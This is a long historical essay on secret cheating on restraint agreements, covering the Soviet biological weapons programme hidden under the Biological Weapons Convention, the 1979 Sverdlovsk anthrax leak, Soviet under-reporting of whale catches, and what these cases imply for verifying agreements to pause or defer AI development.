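# Secret cheating on restraint agreements: Soviet biological weapons, falsified whale catches and the case of AI

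## What is secret defection, and why does it matter for putting off decisions about AI?

Secret defection means breaking an agreement while pretending to keep it. The Soviet Union did this on a very large scale at least twice. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons, a few months after its leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own germ weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, explains that the programme violated the treaty from 1975, when the treaty took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

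The whaling deception began earlier, in 1948, when Soviet fleets started killing far more whales than Moscow declared to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body that sets whaling rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) draws on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists who had sailed with the fleets. It estimates that the Soviets killed 534,119 whales in total, of which 178,726 went unreported.

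Both treaties were restraint agreements, in which rivals each promise not to do something that would benefit them if they did it alone. A whaling nation that takes extra whales keeps all the oil and meat, while every fleet shares the damage to the stock. A state with a secret arsenal of germ weapons has an option in war that its rivals have given up. It is less clear how useful that option was to Moscow, because CISSM still lists as open questions what Soviet leaders meant to use the weapons for and against whom. But leaders only need to believe in the benefit to be tempted to cheat.

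Whether such a promise holds depends a good deal on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. These methods range from satellites, which a state can point at a rival without asking, to inspectors, whom the rival has to let in. Vaynman and Volpe describe a trade-off in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). An agreement has to yield enough information to expose a violation, but inspectors who see that much may also see military weak points and trade secrets unrelated to the deal.

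Checking gets harder when equipment or knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone is little help in predicting how hard checking will be. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on it. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but disease agents are microscopic, and some lethal ones also have peaceful uses. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is in use everywhere, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" for arms control, because only intrusive inspections would catch a cheat, and such inspections also reveal the most secrets.

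They tested this on 24 arms technologies and found five cases in the dead zone. Cyber weapons, armed drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970 led to no agreement. Biotechnology led to the BWC, which they count as moderate support for their theory because the treaty has no verification measures. This is slightly generous, since we would expect no treaty at all under the theory. Still, a treaty without verification is about what we would expect if governments badly wanted a ban but would not accept inspections.

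A whaling fleet is also dual use, because the same boat and harpoon can kill a legal fin whale one day and a protected right whale the next.

### Leaving, objecting and arguing

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the treaty that created the IWC, gave governments several lawful alternatives to cheating when they found a rule inconvenient, and whaling nations used them freely.

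Under Article XI of the whaling convention, a government could withdraw on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January. Norway and the Netherlands did so for a time around 1960, in a quarrel over how to divide the Antarctic catch. A government could also stay in and exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within ninety days of hearing about it. The Soviet Union objected many times, including to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Moscow never withdrew that objection, so, as Ivashchenko and Clapham point out, Russia could officially resume commercial whaling whenever it liked.

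There were also disputes about what a rule meant. Article VIII allowed governments to issue permits for killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", exempt from all the limits. Japan killed thousands of whales under such permits from 1987 on. Critics argued that this was commercial whaling rather than research, and Ivashchenko and Clapham read a 2014 judgment of the International Court of Justice as confirming it. But the permits were not secret, since Article VIII obliges a government to report each one to the IWC at once.

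The drafters of the convention also gave other members the chance to follow a country that openly abandoned restraint. If one government objected to a new rule, the rule bound nobody for a further ninety days, and any other government could object during that time. If a government gave notice of withdrawal, the others had a month after receiving it to give notice that they would leave on the same date.

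Secret defection takes that chance away. The honest parties still bear the disadvantages of restraint, and they set policy using false information. Ivashchenko and Clapham use a similar test to count illegal whale catches. They include a breach of the whaling rules only if the government didn't report it to the IWC or deliberately misreported it. A government that reports catching an undersized whale has broken a rule, but its rivals know about the breach.

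### What the two treaties required

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Members of the BWC went further, promising never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, to destroy any they had or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to transfer them.

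The text neither bans research nor provides for on-site verification, because the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions from a British draft. A laboratory could therefore lawfully study a dangerous pathogen, and no inspectors would check whether the study had turned into weapons development.

The second gap remains. Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group of member states has been trying again since the treaty's 2022 review conference. It works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. It is due to meet again on 7–11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva, acknowledges that many people call the treaty weak, but credits it with a major part in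 keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century. That claim is hard to test, since nobody knows how many states would have built the weapons without a treaty, but the fact that one party broke the ban does not mean the ban had no effect.

The whaling convention was far more detailed. Fifteen governments, including the Soviet government, signed it in December 1946. Its working rules were in an attached Schedule, which the IWC could amend by a three-quarters majority. The first Schedule limited the catch of factory ships in Antarctic waters to 16,000 Blue Whale Units (BWU) a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whalers could therefore take 16,000 blue whales or 32,000 fin whales, depending on what they found, regardless of which species was in trouble.

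The Schedule banned killing right whales and gray whales, except by aboriginal people for their own consumption. It also banned killing calves and the mothers accompanying them. The minimum length was 70 feet for a blue whale and 55 for a fin whale, with shorter limits for whales that went to land stations as local food. Crews had to use a steel tape with a spiked handle that stuck into the deck planking, and stretch the tape in a straight line from the point of the upper jaw to the notch in the tail.

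The IWC relied on whaling governments to monitor their own fleets and report honestly. Every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors, but the government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them. Governments sent weekly Antarctic catch figures to a statistics bureau in Sandefjord, Norway, and those figures determined when the season closed for everyone. If a crew broke a rule, its own government was supposed to prosecute the offence and report it to the IWC. Foreign observers came aboard only from 1972, under the International Observer Scheme.

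A state could break the BWC by keeping quiet about what went on in certain buildings and denying it when challenged. Breaking the whaling convention, however, required reporting false numbers year after year, and outsiders can study those numbers.

### Decisions that might wait

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no end date, a deferral agreement is a temporary restraint agreement. The parties promise not to take a particular decision until a later date or until a condition is met. People want such agreements for AI mainly because they worry about speed.

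MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends held, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the models about tenfold. While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth adds little to the total. Once its share rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

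Those trends date from March 2025 and may change. But the case for deferral needs only the weaker claim that large choices will arrive faster than institutions can think them through. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast, while people think no faster than they did before. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

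Many of these decisions about AI would be hard to reverse. Societies might have to settle what rights digital minds should have, if any, or who may claim the resources of the Solar System. The starkest case is the settlement of other stars. A star system may be easy to defend once occupied, so the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a sceptic who would put off nearly all of these choices and leave them to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The sceptic thinks the only urgent task is alignment, which means getting such a system to pursue the aims its makers intend, because an aligned system can help with everything else and the other problems no longer matter if alignment fails.

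They grant part of this. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. But they argue that waiting is a mistake when a problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and it would then control the later superintelligence that could have undone the coup. Waiting is also a mistake when an opportunity closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last significant international agreement on outer space has stayed largely unchanged for nearly sixty years.

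Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so they could agree to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to sign. A party that pulls ahead after signing also has less reason to keep the deal, because it has less to gain from restraint than it had at the start.

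In most of this discussion, "deferring" means leaving a problem to a later and more capable AI, which a government can do on its own. Only one of the examples is an agreement to defer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might agree not to send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement. Countries could similarly agree to put off giving AI systems political rights or command of armies, although some of these promises would be much easier to check than others.

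A deferral agreement could also cover the building of AI itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when their systems reach the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.

Under any such agreement, a party that waits loses if its rival only pretends to wait. A country that kept its promise about space probes might learn at the end of the term that a rival's probes had left years before. In the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* models, both countries do better by stopping, because the risk of catastrophe and the costs of development fall, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. An AI effort that a state hides from the other parties is called a covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check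 limits on AI research, includes a group of methods for finding or preventing such projects. The danger increases with delay because computing power keeps growing while both sides honour the pause. A country that starts cheating late can therefore make the same progress faster than one that starts early, which leaves the honest side less time to respond.

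## How did the Soviet Union build biological weapons under a treaty that banned them?

The BWC began as a British proposal. On 10 July 1969 Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva that dealt with biological weapons alone. Diplomats had usually treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep it that way. The Soviet representative warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the U.S. Department of State's short history of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The United States backed Britain. Biological weapons looked easier to ban, because many governments kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would want firm assurance about their rivals before giving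 them up.

The deadlock ended on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies changed their position and submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins. American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on a common text by August. The UN General Assembly endorsed it on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining.

Accounts differ on what the two superpowers took out of the British draft. Milton Leitenberg, the weapons scholar who wrote the CISSM summary, says they removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. But in the spring of 1971 Kissinger told President Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Both relied on UN bodies to investigate after a complaint. Kissinger is probably more reliable on this point, because American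 officials were working from the two drafts at the time. His account also fits with what Mulley told Parliament in Hansard (1969), that no advance inspection could guarantee that a country was not making the weapons illicitly.

The British draft contained an outright ban on use and gave the UN Secretary-General a role in investigating alleged attacks. Joseph Godber, another British minister, named these as the main differences from the final text in Hansard (1971), after negotiators had settled it. Neither provision would have exposed a secret laboratory. So the superpowers probably did not remove inspections from the treaty, since the British draft had never included them. The research ban would have made early work on weapons illegal, but nobody would have checked for that either.

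### Why Washington did not insist on inspections

Nixon had renounced all biological warfare on 25 November 1969 and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. The army began destroying them in July 1971 at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*. The United States was therefore giving up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Kissinger told Nixon that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted unilaterally.

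He gave two further reasons for doing without inspections. To work, inspections would have to be extraordinarily intrusive for the United States as well as the Soviet Union, and biological weapons were of "questionable utility" anyway. Every agency in Washington therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

The "hence" needs more support, since the lack of a stronger system doesn't make a weak one adequate. A weak system is adequate only if few governments will want to cheat, which in this case depended on the weapons being nearly useless. American officials had judged them so for their own forces, but Kissinger did not discuss whether Soviet generals agreed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff did raise a concern about the draft in September 1971, but it was about the missing ban on use.

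The treaty also did not seem important enough to fight over. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers advised that the BWC was less important than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 nuclear weapons agreement. He suggested holding the signing ceremony at the State Department, although the White House had hosted the one for the nuclear treaty.

France refused to sign. Its representative told the United Nations in November 1971 that the BWC would be a first step towards "disarmament without control", and that it banned weapons nobody was likely to use but did not address the real dangers. He also objected that countries would have to rely on their own means of observation, which only some had. France passed a domestic law against biological weapons in 1972 and joined the treaty in 1984. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a sham.

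The French complaint was reasonable by the standards of the time. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* compares the BWC with other treaties of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, and Latin American governments set up an agency to police their own ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and radar to check their missile agreements. Under the BWC, a government that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations and then complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

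The wording of the ban also made a weapons program easier to hide. The BWC forbids agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not list forbidden germs and leaves "peaceful purposes" largely undefined. Work on vaccines and protective equipment is lawful, so the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with it.

The treaty clearly required its parties to get rid of their existing weapons within nine months of its entry into force, which meant by the end of 1975. In January 1976 the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they had complied. The Soviet leadership was discussing the destruction of its stockpiles in November 1986, according to Politburo papers that Leitenberg cites, and the work apparently did not start until late 1989.

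### The decision to expand

The main history of the Soviet programme is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to FAS's summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two men spent about ten years on their research and interviewed about a dozen scientists from the programme and dozens of other people. They had to rely on interviews because the archives are closed and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

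*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the gaps in the evidence. The officers who ran the programme have never discussed it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat, and even its managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions. The account of 1971 below is therefore largely a reconstruction based on people who were not present when the decisions were made.

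The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was doing so badly that it might have faded away around the time Nixon closed the American one. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in Biopreparat, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas offers two explanations. Most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons made other weapons of mass destruction unnecessary, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had the backing of Stalin and then Khrushchev until 1964. Many Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology.

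Zilinskas credits two men with reviving the Soviet biological weapons program. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, while still in his thirties, and then one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. He probably learned about genetic engineering from his many contacts in the West. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that the country needed the new biology for weapons. He reportedly modeled it on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Pasechnik never saw the memorandum and knew of it only from friends in the Academy.

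The second man was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had organised the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and had directed the biological weapons programme since the 1950s. Smirnov had to answer colleagues who thought his programme was not solving any problems. With Ovchinnikov's science, he could offer them something new and warn that the Americans might apply the same discoveries first.

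Smirnov's support mattered because the General Staff probably made the real decision. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the Ministry of Defence. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff settled the military case, while Ovchinnikov persuaded Brezhnev that biotechnology in general was important. Once officials knew that Brezhnev favoured something, they carried it out without asking many questions.

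The date of the decision is slightly uncertain. Leitenberg places the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971, within weeks of the UN vote in favour of the treaty. Zilinskas puts the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971 and mentions a top-secret edict of 1971. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute has spoken of three joint decrees by the party and the government, the first in 1973. These dates may refer to different documents, none of which is public. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas agree that the decision came before the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, which means it did not sign in good faith.

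It is harder to say whether Moscow was already planning to cheat when it changed its negotiating position in March 1971. If it decided to cheat only at the end of that year, Soviet diplomats may have been negotiating sincerely in the spring. Few people knew about the programme, so the diplomats may have been sincere right up to the signing.

### Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence

The 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which formally came into being in April 1974. That year the government also issued an open edict on using biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The open edict started a real civilian programme and gave the Soviet Union an innocent reason to build laboratories, train specialists and buy equipment.

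Biopreparat officially belonged to the state's civilian microbiological industry, but it reported to the Ministry of Defence's new 15th Directorate, which the General Staff had set up to run the expanded weapons programme. Smirnov headed the directorate until 1985. Reserve officers ran Biopreparat, beginning with a major general.

The programme's four main parts were Biopreparat and the facilities under the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. The Ministry of Defence was the customer. It kept the most sensitive work, had its own secret institutes, ran the tests and decided how its forces might use the weapons. Biopreparat brought in the civilian scientists and the new genetics, and worked on both weapons and defences against them. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against livestock and crops. The programme also drew on five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, including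 Ovchinnikov's. The Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated arms production, took on so much responsibility for the programme that Leitenberg and Zilinskas consider its role crucial.

Biopreparat is the best-known part of the programme because some of its staff defected and others, who stayed in Russia, published memoirs or gave interviews. They had learned most of what they knew about the military side from officers, while working together or over a drink. The military institutes may have been the more important half of the programme, but outsiders still know very little about them.

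Estimates of the program's size vary in what they include. In Leitenberg's summary for CISSM, Biopreparat and the three ministries together had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat alone had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities by 1988, but that total probably includes sites that had little to do with weapons, because by then Biopreparat also controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Its smaller weapons core consisted of five large research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants, along with various design and instrument workshops.

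Biopreparat is usually estimated to have employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. That figure includes employees who did not knowingly work on weapons, but it leaves out everyone who worked for the ministries, so the programme as a whole employed more people.

### How the concealment worked

The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. This industry gave the weapons program a very good cover story, or "legend" as Soviet officials called it, because a new microbiology institute or factory looked like an ordinary part of the industry. Since the late 1950s, the state had also been building civilian plants that could switch to making biological weapons in wartime, and Biopreparat took over two of them in 1974.

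The cover was convincing partly because much of it was true. Soviet military scientists had a long record of useful work on infectious disease. By 1940 they had developed the strains for an animal anthrax vaccine. Soviet vets gave it to more than 2 million animals during the Second World War, and to 140 million in 1960. Anthrax deaths among domestic animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. Scientists often worked on weapons and defences in the same institutes. If a visitor asked why a laboratory kept dangerous germs, staff could have truthfully described the vaccine work and left out the weapons.

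The Soviet government gave different audiences different explanations. It told the public that the work was for medicine and agriculture. If somebody learned that the military was involved, officials could say that the research was defensive, which the BWC allows. The Russian government still says this. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists who knew they were making weapons that the United States was secretly doing the same. All of those whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings, and some found them crude. Scientists who believed the KGB could see their work as catching up with a country that was already cheating.

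The authorities also strictly compartmentalised knowledge of the programme. Access required a special "F" clearance, which very few officials or officers held between 1969 and 1971. Zilinskas explains that the programme was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal. The leaders called it "Special Problems" in Politburo papers.

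Interviews with former high-level Soviet planners and analysts suggest how well the secrecy worked. American researchers interviewed them about Cold War strategy between 1990 and 1993. The two resulting volumes discuss nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, but the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in them. Some of the planners may have been hiding the program, though Zilinskas thinks most of the General Staff had never known about it.

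The programme kept some weapons in stock, but for a major war it relied on what Leitenberg calls mobilisation capacity. At least seven or eight plants could begin large-scale production within a year of an order. In peacetime such a plant could make ordinary products or stand idle, so an outsider who got in would not have found a weapon. These plants were also harder to judge legally than a stockpile, because the BWC bans making and keeping the agents, and equipment designed to use them as weapons, but does not explicitly ban spare factory capacity. A government caught with such a plant could have argued for a long time over whether it had broken the treaty.

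Finally, Soviet leaders lied to other governments, a habit much older than the treaty. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov boasted in a speech that the Soviet Union was fully prepared to answer gas and germ attacks in kind. His colleagues thought this a serious blunder, because it contradicted Soviet propaganda that only capitalist states had such weapons. From 1949 Moscow also accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in Korea. Leitenberg considers all of these accusations fabrications.

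After 1975 Soviet officials had to pretend to comply with the treaty, and their best-documented lies date from the last two years of the Soviet Union. Between May 1990 and July 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied to President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and Secretary of State Baker that it existed. Politburo documents show that he knew it did. But military officials habitually misled Gorbachev and the rest of the Politburo, so he may not have known everything he was denying.

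### Why Moscow wanted the weapons

Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine what the programme was for. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be true.

According to Zilinskas, nearly all the former scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential person in winning support for the new programme. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons. In their view, he wanted to rescue Soviet biology, or to gain power and hand out money within it, and the military had the money. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is authentic, though it fits what historians know about Soviet science, where researchers depended on a single patron and learned to present their work as whatever the patron wanted.

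Ovchinnikov's lobbying explains the timing well, and why a programme the army had thought of closing came back as an ambitious genetics project. I still give it less weight than the scientists did, because they knew the Academy's side of the story but not the General Staff's. It also doesn't explain why the generals accepted the offer, or why the programme kept going for twenty years after Soviet biology had its new laboratories.

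The military had its own reasons for wanting biological weapons. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in the overall balance of power, and Soviet officers tended to want any new technology that the Americans might turn into a weapon. They also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. A senior Soviet general later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the scientists whom the weapons were for, many said China.

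Zilinskas also describes a possible attack on American survivors of a nuclear war, intended to stop the United States from recovering before the Soviet Union. Leitenberg's findings make it doubtful that this was ever a working plan. He found no evidence that the Soviet military had a way to deliver biological weapons to the American mainland outside Alaska, and concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China. Advocates could still have used the idea to argue for the programme in 1971, when nobody knew what the weapons would eventually be able to do.

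Moscow could hope for surprise, since its enemies would have no defence against weapons they did not know about. The BWC made surprise easier, because countries that honoured it had less reason to expect an attack. Deterrence is a poor explanation for the programme, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone and Moscow had given up the option of openly threatening to use biological weapons when it signed the treaty.

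There may have been a political motive as well. Brezhnev was improving relations with Washington, and some of his colleagues objected. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credit and technology for a while but would continue its massive military programmes and could take a harder line by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas suggests that the expanded biological programme would have reassured the critics. If he is right, Brezhnev signed the treaty to improve relations with the Americans and broke it partly to placate opponents of that policy at home.

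These motives would have mattered less if Moscow had expected to be caught. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. Kissinger's officials had assumed that nobody would bother to cheat over weapons of so little value, but the Soviet leadership was willing to cheat because the weapons might have some value and it seemed unlikely to be caught.

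### Did the Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

The remaining explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the United States had kept a secret programme of its own. They had some grounds to think so, because from 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. The deception continued after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was still running a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

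Leitenberg and Zilinskas have been somewhat inconsistent about how much damage the deception did. In their book they called the operation "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also wrote that a false belief about American work on anthrax may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

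His evidence for this is suggestive but fairly thin. He points out that the operation ended before anyone signed the BWC, but it ran between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. He also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the American deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and would not necessarily explain a choice that other people had made fifteen years earlier. Soviet intelligence never identified a place where the supposed American programme could have operated after 1971. That is a good reason to doubt that belief in it sustained the Soviet programme for two decades, but it is weak evidence about why the Soviet programme began.

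Soviet officials had reasons to be suspicious even without a double agent. In 1970 an American army journal for senior officers ran a lead article speculating about "ethnic weapons", agents that would harm only some populations. A similar article in a Soviet journal would normally have meant that the leadership approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers read the American one the same way. Soviet military intelligence also had a record of exaggerating American capabilities, which helped the generals get money for the projects they wanted.

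The belief that the Americans were cheating was useful even to officials who may not have held it. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their own reports that the American programme had ended. Smirnov would have had good reason to insist, whether or not he believed it, that the programme had only moved into companies and universities, and nobody on the General Staff could easily have proved him wrong. The Soviet programme had also begun in 1928, when, by Leitenberg's account, no other country had one, so it had never depended on an American rival. I suspect that the belief in American cheating made the expansion easier to justify and staff, but that something like it would probably have gone ahead anyway.

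The Americans tried to show that they had stopped. Foreign journalists watched the destruction of their stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation through former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. He complained that the visit had been superficial. He may have been looking for a reason to complain, but a tour of a few buildings could not rule out a programme somewhere else. The BWC gave the United States no better way to prove that it was complying, which made it easier for Smirnov and the KGB to keep claiming that it wasn't.

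## Why did suspicion of the Soviet weapons programme not end it?

Outsiders had good reason to suspect the Soviet programme four years after the BWC took effect. In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The Soviet army had a microbiology laboratory there called Compound 19. Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, American officials charged at the time that an accident had occurred at a military plant mass-producing anthrax. Soviet and then Russian officials blamed diseased meat or other natural causes for ten years.

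### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The official story that contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak was believable because parts of it were true. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and that sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April. People can catch anthrax by eating or handling infected animals. Local officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and they stopped vehicles entering the city from the south so that they could confiscate and burn such meat. Many of these officials may have believed the story, since soldiers took little or no part in the public health work.

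Other measures did not fit the story well. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most victims lived, and the authorities asphalted several unpaved streets. Both steps make more sense if spores had come from the air. The KGB also confiscated the hospital and public health records.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, repeatedly asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists visit the city. In 1986 they invited him to Moscow instead, to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of the doctors came to the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson and three of his later co-authors heard them and found their account plausible, but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infections.

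Believing the doctors' account was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The account was consistent and involved real sick animals, and their hosts could not test it without knowing who had died and where the victims had been.

Meselson's team finally worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. By then the Russian government had used KGB records to draw up a list of 68 people who had died, in order to compensate their families. The team compared the list with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors, mainly to find out where each person had been before falling ill. In all, the team had data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

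The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April 1979. Sixty had worked or lived in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, whereas tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it.

Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped establish the date. They had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind at the city's airport blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month.

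Livestock died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory. So the same cloud probably killed the animals that officials had blamed. The Soviet doctors had dated the animal outbreak to late March, before any people fell ill, but the earliest animal deaths for which the team found a documented diagnosis were on 5 April.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military laboratory during the day on 2 April. Meselson called this "definitive proof", but it proved only that there had been a leak, not that the laboratory was making weapons. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that a lawful defensive laboratory could have held. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a better vaccine. The team left open what the staff had been doing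 and what had gone wrong.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later told PBS Frontline that the cause was an exhaust filter that workers had forgotten to replace. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The filter story is plausible, but Alibek probably had it second-hand, because he worked for Biopreparat rather than the army laboratory. His death estimate is hard to accept, because even at a ceramics works in the path of the cloud, about 2.8 kilometres downwind, only about 2 per cent of the workers in the main pipe shop caught anthrax.

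### Yellow rain

While the argument over Sverdlovsk continued, the United States made a second accusation on much weaker evidence. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said the United States had physical evidence that fungal toxins were being used as weapons in Southeast Asia, and he blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. The affair became known as "yellow rain" because refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill. The BWC covers toxins as well as germs, so this too was an accusation of breaking the treaty.

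Meselson was among the scientists who disputed the charge. He and several colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen grains whose protein had been digested. They argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes fly out in swarms and defecate together. British government chemists tested their own samples for the toxins and found none. The US government never withdrew the charge and some scholars still defend it, but many scientists came to regard it as a mistake.

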